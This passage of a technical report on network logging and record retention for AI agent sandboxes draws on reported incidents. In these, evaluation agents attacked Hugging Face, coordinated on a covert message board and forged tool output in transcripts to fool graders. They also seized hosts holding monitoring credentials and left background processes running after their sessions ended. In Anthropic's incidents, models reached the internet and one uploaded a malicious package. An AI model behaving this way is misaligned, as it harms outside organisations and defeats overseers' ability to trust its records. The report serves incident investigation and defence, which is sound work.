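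None of the matches required a port number or an accurate clock. An operator can prepare for this kind of comparison by making its proxy logs searchable by outside account names, its own hostnames, and fingerprints of the keys its sessions send. Such a search identifies the company responsible, and perhaps the evaluation, but it doesn't identify the session on its own.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct from outside

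Hugging Face published its full report on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison gives the report's title as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of about 163 recovered actions an hour over four and a half days.

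Much of the evidence came from the attackers' side. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the external code sandbox. Its investigators matched the logged actions to shell commands and to submissions to the evaluation program that ran there, then compared the actions with Hugging Face's own logs, particularly those from its dataset-processing machines, API and pods.

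Each set of logs made up for a weakness in the other. The agents had administrator rights on the external sandbox and could have altered its logs, but they would have had to alter Hugging Face's logs in the same way for the two to agree. Hugging Face's logs recorded what arrived but not the commands that produced it. Because the investigators recovered only some of the sandbox's logs, the figure of 17,600 is a minimum.

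The logs were too large to read by hand, and the agents had encrypted many of their payloads. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face could not count the sessions because hundreds of them had worked through one external sandbox, which hid them much as a NAT hides the machines behind it. Its first disclosure mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and the later summary refers to "the agent" as if there were only one. Investigators with access to OpenAI's transcripts later put the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

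OpenAI dates the first command agents ran inside the external sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's count. The likely reason for the gap is that Hugging Face also counted submissions to the evaluation program, which could have begun before any agent took control of the sandbox. Anyone merging two organisations' records should check what each counts as an action before treating such a gap as an error.

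### Counting 1,200 agents

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. In the report, "agent" means a single run, that is, one agent session.

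The investigators' first source was the agents' message board. By July, the agents were posting messages as directory names in Artifactory, and OpenAI saved a copy of that part of its storage on 20 July. The agents habitually started their messages with "zz", so the investigators could pick out about 1.2 million relevant entries from the roughly 20 million in the copy. Most were fragments of files. After reassembly, the relevant entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

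The second source was a set of transcripts, and the way OpenAI chose them made a large difference. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, and supplied about 285 transcripts. It later checked this set against about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only a quarter of them to a transcript. It then ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that contained the board's location and "zz", which returned 1,196. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

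From these sources, METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the message board. An AI model then read the transcripts and classified about 700 of the agents as participants in the attack. The second figure is less certain because it depends on the model's judgement, and METR found that its AI assistants made a number of mistakes in other parts of the work.

To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the tool call that wrote each one:

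| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Traced to a specific tool call | 93 |
| Traced to an agent, but not to the tool call | 6 |
| Not traced to any agent | 1 |

The six partial matches show that a transcript can omit some of an agent's activity. Some of the messages were posted after the agent's transcript ended, including one from a background process that was still posting hours later. Two others came from work that a container reset had wiped from the transcript. The agent that wrote them later found them and had no memory of sending them. METR estimates that resets erased about 3 to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

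The names on the board were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that the holder of a particular key had written the message, but investigators still needed the transcripts to tie that key to a session.

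#### Times rebuilt from the agents' own output

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within its limits on time and computing. The investigators therefore looked for tool outputs that happened to include the current time, such as the date in a web server's reply. They estimated the times in between by assuming that each step took equally long.

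METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times, one by one, and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, which makes the test easier than the real task. The estimates were sometimes badly wrong near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times were sparse, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

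METR's time estimates are accurate enough to recount a five-day attack, but not to match a transcript to a translation record. In the running example, an error of three seconds left two users as candidates for port 41873, and a typical METR estimate would be off by 12 seconds. The agent's surroundings can also supply a false time, as Li and colleagues showed in their tests of coding agents. A platform that timestamps every tool call from its own clock avoids both problems with almost no overhead.

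### Checking a transcript against the network

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, were false in places. The agents had learned to interfere with the software that carries out tool calls, so a transcript could record output the command never produced, or a command other than the one that ran. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

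METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and the steps that set them up remained visible in the transcripts. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the program that graded them rather than a human investigator. But METR cannot rule out subtler falsifications, and its AI classifier missed some cases that investigators found by other means.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent succeeded in changing an entry after the platform had written it, and METR found no such success either. The distinction matters little to an investigator, because an entry that was false from the start is as misleading as an altered one.

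A network record made outside the sandbox does not depend on what the tool software reports. If the agent can't write to the place where the operator stores it, the operator can compare it with the transcript:

| Transcript | Network record | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A command contacts a site | A matching connection | The two agree, although the content may still differ |
| A command contacts a site | No connection | False output, a blocked attempt, an answer from a cache or a lost record |
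| No command uses the network | A connection | A hidden command, a background process or work erased by a reset |
| The transcript has ended | A connection | A process that outlived the agent, or a transcript cut short |

This comparison would have exposed the background process that kept posting to the board. It would also have shown both halves of a session that lost its memory in a reset, because a reset does not undo connections already made. It could not have detected most simple tests of falsified output, such as the "REAL" example, because printing a word creates no traffic.

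The OpenAI incident also shows a limit of flow records. When an agent reached the internet through Artifactory, a recorder at its sandbox would have logged only a connection to Artifactory, as if the agent were installing a package. The outside destination would be in Artifactory's own log, but the agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, so that log might not be reliable. A firewall beyond Artifactory could still record the destinations, but the operator would have to match Artifactory's outgoing connections to the sandboxes' connections by time and size.

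METR's investigators saw no successful deletions from the message board and think OpenAI's copy of it is sound. They can't be certain, because OpenAI made the copy only after agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines that stored the board. By 19 July, agents had also taken over a host and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Hosts therefore have to send network records elsewhere within seconds, using credentials that nothing in the research environment can reach.

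### Anthropic's search for sessions that reached the internet

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, which the company began two days after OpenAI's disclosure without having received a complaint. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had left access open. When Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

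The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. To choose the transcripts quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked the set of runs containing that incident. Those runs also turned out to have internet access. According to Anthropic's later assessment, staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subagent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The incidents consisted of seven runs, so roughly one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to a known incident.

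Text is a poor guide to network use. A transcript can contain a web address because the agent read it in a manual, and an agent can run a program that opens connections without printing an address. An index of connections by session would answer the question directly:

```
for each session in an environment that should have no internet access:
    list every connection to a public address
```

For a sealed environment, the query should return an empty list. Any entry should trigger an alarm the day it appears, which in the fourth case would have been in January instead of August. The query covers every session whose traffic the operator records, so nobody has to guess beforehand which runs might have had internet access.

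The index would also be small. If each of the 481 million transcripts were a session that contacted ten destinations, and each destination took 100 bytes to record, the index would be 481 GB. That fits on one disk, and searching it would take minutes.

A connection to a public address also looks the same in the index whether or not the agent believes the internet is real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, these statements misled them too, and they would have missed the incident.

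The index would have left much unchanged. Anthropic writes that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, so part of the problem was too little review. When a partner runs the test environment, the partner's logs record some of the connections under its own machine names. Anthropic could search those records by session only if the partner also recorded Anthropic's ID for each run.

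Many of the 481 million transcripts presumably came from runs that were allowed to use the internet. For those runs, the operator can't tell research from an attack using only a list of connections. They can shorten the list by removing destinations the task needs, but a person or a model still has to read the remaining transcripts.

The index would also have missed most of the victims in one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. The index would show the upload and whatever Claude connected to afterwards, but not the downloads, which ran between the registry and the 15 systems and never crossed the test environment's network. No network record could show why the model uploaded the package, so Anthropic had to study the transcript and rerun parts of it with changed evidence.

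### How long to keep the records

The delays in these cases give a basis for choosing a retention period. Where the published accounts name only a month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay:

| Event | When investigators needed the record | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, 9 July | 20 July, when the companies connected their cases | 11 days |
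| First known write by OpenAI's agents to an outside platform, 26 May | 20 July | 55 days |
| First known file that agents left in OpenAI's Artifactory, 20 April | 20 July | 91 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | 182 to 242 days |

An operator that deleted its network logs after 14 days would still have had the relevant logs in the first case, with three days to spare, but not in the others. Under a 90-day limit, the record of the April file would have been deleted one day too early. Even a 180-day limit would have been too short for the January incident, because the records would have been deleted before anyone discovered it.

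Investigating an incident takes more time after it is discovered. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an outside investigation runs for an initial eight weeks. Adding those 56 days to the longest delay before discovery, 242 days, gives 298 days, and another two months for a partner or an affected company to answer questions brings the total to about a year. A year is therefore a reasonable minimum but not a generous one, because the table includes only incidents that somebody found, and any that remain undiscovered already have longer delays.

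The operator doesn't have to keep everything for a year. To trace a connection to a session after that long, it needs the session register, the history of sandbox addresses, the NAT's port settings or block records, and the proxy's connection entries or an index made from them. Full URLs and decrypted request details take up more space and reveal more about users, so the operator can delete them after 90 days unless an investigation needs them.

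A small platform can afford to store its translation records. At 1.8 GB a day, the 252-slot example would produce about 660 GB a year before compression. A platform with 380,000 sandboxes would produce about a petabyte of translation records a year, but only about a terabyte of block records. It could keep the block records for a year and the records of individual connections for 90 days.

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete records early, but it matters much less for tests and training runs, which usually serve no customer. All the incidents in the table came from such runs, and their operators can keep network records for more than a year with little harm. For customers' sessions, pseudonyms and restricted access make keeping records for a year easier to justify. An operator that chooses a shorter period should know which of these delays that period would not cover.

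An alert should immediately suspend deletion of records for every session it might involve, even if responders let the sessions continue. OpenAI's responders had linked the port scanning to an evaluation by 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest. Operators should also keep transcripts and network records for the same length of time. An operator that keeps transcripts for eight months but connection logs for only thirty days can reread in August what an agent reported in January, but cannot check it against the logs.
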